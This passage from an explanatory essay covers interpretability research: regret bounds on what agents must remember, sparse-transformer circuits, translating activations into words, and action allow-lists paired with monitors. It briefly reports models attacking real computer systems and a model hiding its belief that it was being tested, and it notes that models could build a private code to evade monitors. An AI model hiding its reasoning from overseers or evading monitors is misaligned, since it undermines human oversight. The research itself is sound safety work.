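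These parts differ by subject, whereas a designer usually wants parts that differ by function, such as seeing, remembering and moving. Han and colleagues also examined only neurons in the feed-forward blocks, not the attention mechanism that moves information between words. The AI company Anthropic describes a "mental workspace" in its language model Claude that is closer to a working memory and holds thoughts that don't appear in the model's output. This workspace emerged during training, without anyone assigning it that role.

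### What success requires of a memory

Engineers can also learn something about a network's contents from its performance alone. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) treats each task as a bet and proves that any agent that does well enough on certain tasks must retain certain information, whatever its design.

The digit agent sees a 2 in one trial and a 7 in another. When the question mark appears, the two trials look identical. The agent then bets on whether drawing a 2 will earn a reward, which happens 90% of the time after a 2 and 10% of the time after a 7. An agent that remembers the digit can win 90% of its bets. If the agent's internal state is the same in both trials, it has to bet the same way in both and will win only 50% on average.

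Nayebi measures the shortfall as *regret*, which is 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's chance of success and V* is the best possible chance. Here it is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. More generally,

average regret ≥ q · 2γ/(1 + 2γ),

where γ is how far the two probabilities are from 50% (0.4 in this case), and q is the share of test cases in which the agent's state fails to distinguish such a pair. If q is a tenth, the average regret is at least 0.044. An agent with less regret than that must be confusing fewer pairs.

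Similar reasoning shows that a successful agent must have some information about the results of its actions. Simple bets reveal only whether the agent can tell which outcome is more likely. To recover the actual probabilities, a tester has to offer bets against known odds. If the tester uses ten evenly spaced odds and the agent always chooses the better bet, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most five percentage points.

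All this depends on what the tasks require. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026), Nayebi's later account for a wider audience, gives the counterexample of a thermostat, which can keep a room at the right temperature by reacting to the current reading, without predicting anything.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent has a separate memory module. Nayebi uses "memory" to mean any function of the agent's history that its choices depend on. The ball-catching agent's visual module stored the previous frame and its working-memory module did nothing, but the agent would still satisfy the theorem.

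Another result, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity", covers tests that fall into separate groups. If some tests are about the digit and others are about which places the agent has searched, the agent must retain both kinds of information, but it can store them together. For example, the single number 37 could mean that the agent last searched place 3 and saw a 7. Nayebi expects specialised modules to appear as agents become more capable, but the theorem doesn't require them. An engineer can infer from good performance that the agent has stored the digit, but she needs probes and interventions to find out where.

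### Training a network to be readable

Another option, between designing modules and searching a finished network, is to train a network to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the parameters had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it easier to follow what it does.

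For each of 20 simple tasks involving Python code, researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections:

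1. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another indicates whether the mark is single or double.
2. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. The model uses the copied signal to choose the closing mark.

With the rest of the model frozen, the circuit still did the task almost perfectly. Disabling only the circuit made performance much worse. This is stronger evidence than a label based on when a neuron is active, because it shows the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task.

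Another circuit decides whether a list is inside another list by counting brackets, which it does by averaging a signal over all the text so far. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a nested list has two open brackets among ten tokens, the average is 0.2. With 40 tokens, it falls to 0.05, and the model might mistake the nested list for a simple one. The researchers predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and they did. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. Predicting failures in untested cases is one of the main things engineers want from known parts.

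Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three sparse-model circuits they studied by hand, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses only 9, so these components may do other things as well. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and haven't found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

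Sparse training therefore has a trade-off much like that of modules. In a model of a given size, setting more parameters to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve the trade-off. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes reducing the computation needed by either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models. As a step towards extraction, Gao and colleagues have trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between them at every layer, but the results are preliminary.

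Sparse training makes a network's parts easier to find, but the designer still can't decide in advance which neurons will handle quotation marks. She has to work out each part's role after training.

### Reading a network after training

Researchers who study ordinary trained networks have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding all of a network's mechanisms by breaking it into parts, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

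One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, and another is that the need has become more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. Anthropic also has to investigate cases of its models behaving badly, including attacks on real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

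Translating a network's activity into words has proved more practical than explaining all its mechanisms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe a method that uses two language models. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the network into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

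During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true or readable descriptions. The two models could in principle develop a private code within ordinary-looking sentences, as could the sender and receiver of a message between modules.

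Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in their work on Claude's workspace. It reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but Lindsey doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. With a designed interface, if the digit agent's visual module sends the label "2", working memory receives that label. A translated description, however, is only a commentary on the network's activity, like the thought bubbles in videos of Spaun, and it might be wrong.

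Engineers can use both approaches in one agent. If a language model chooses the agent's actions, an engineer could limit it to a fixed list and have a monitor translate the model's internal activity into words. The list would still block a forbidden action if the translation was wrong, and the translation might reveal a bad reason for requesting an allowed action.
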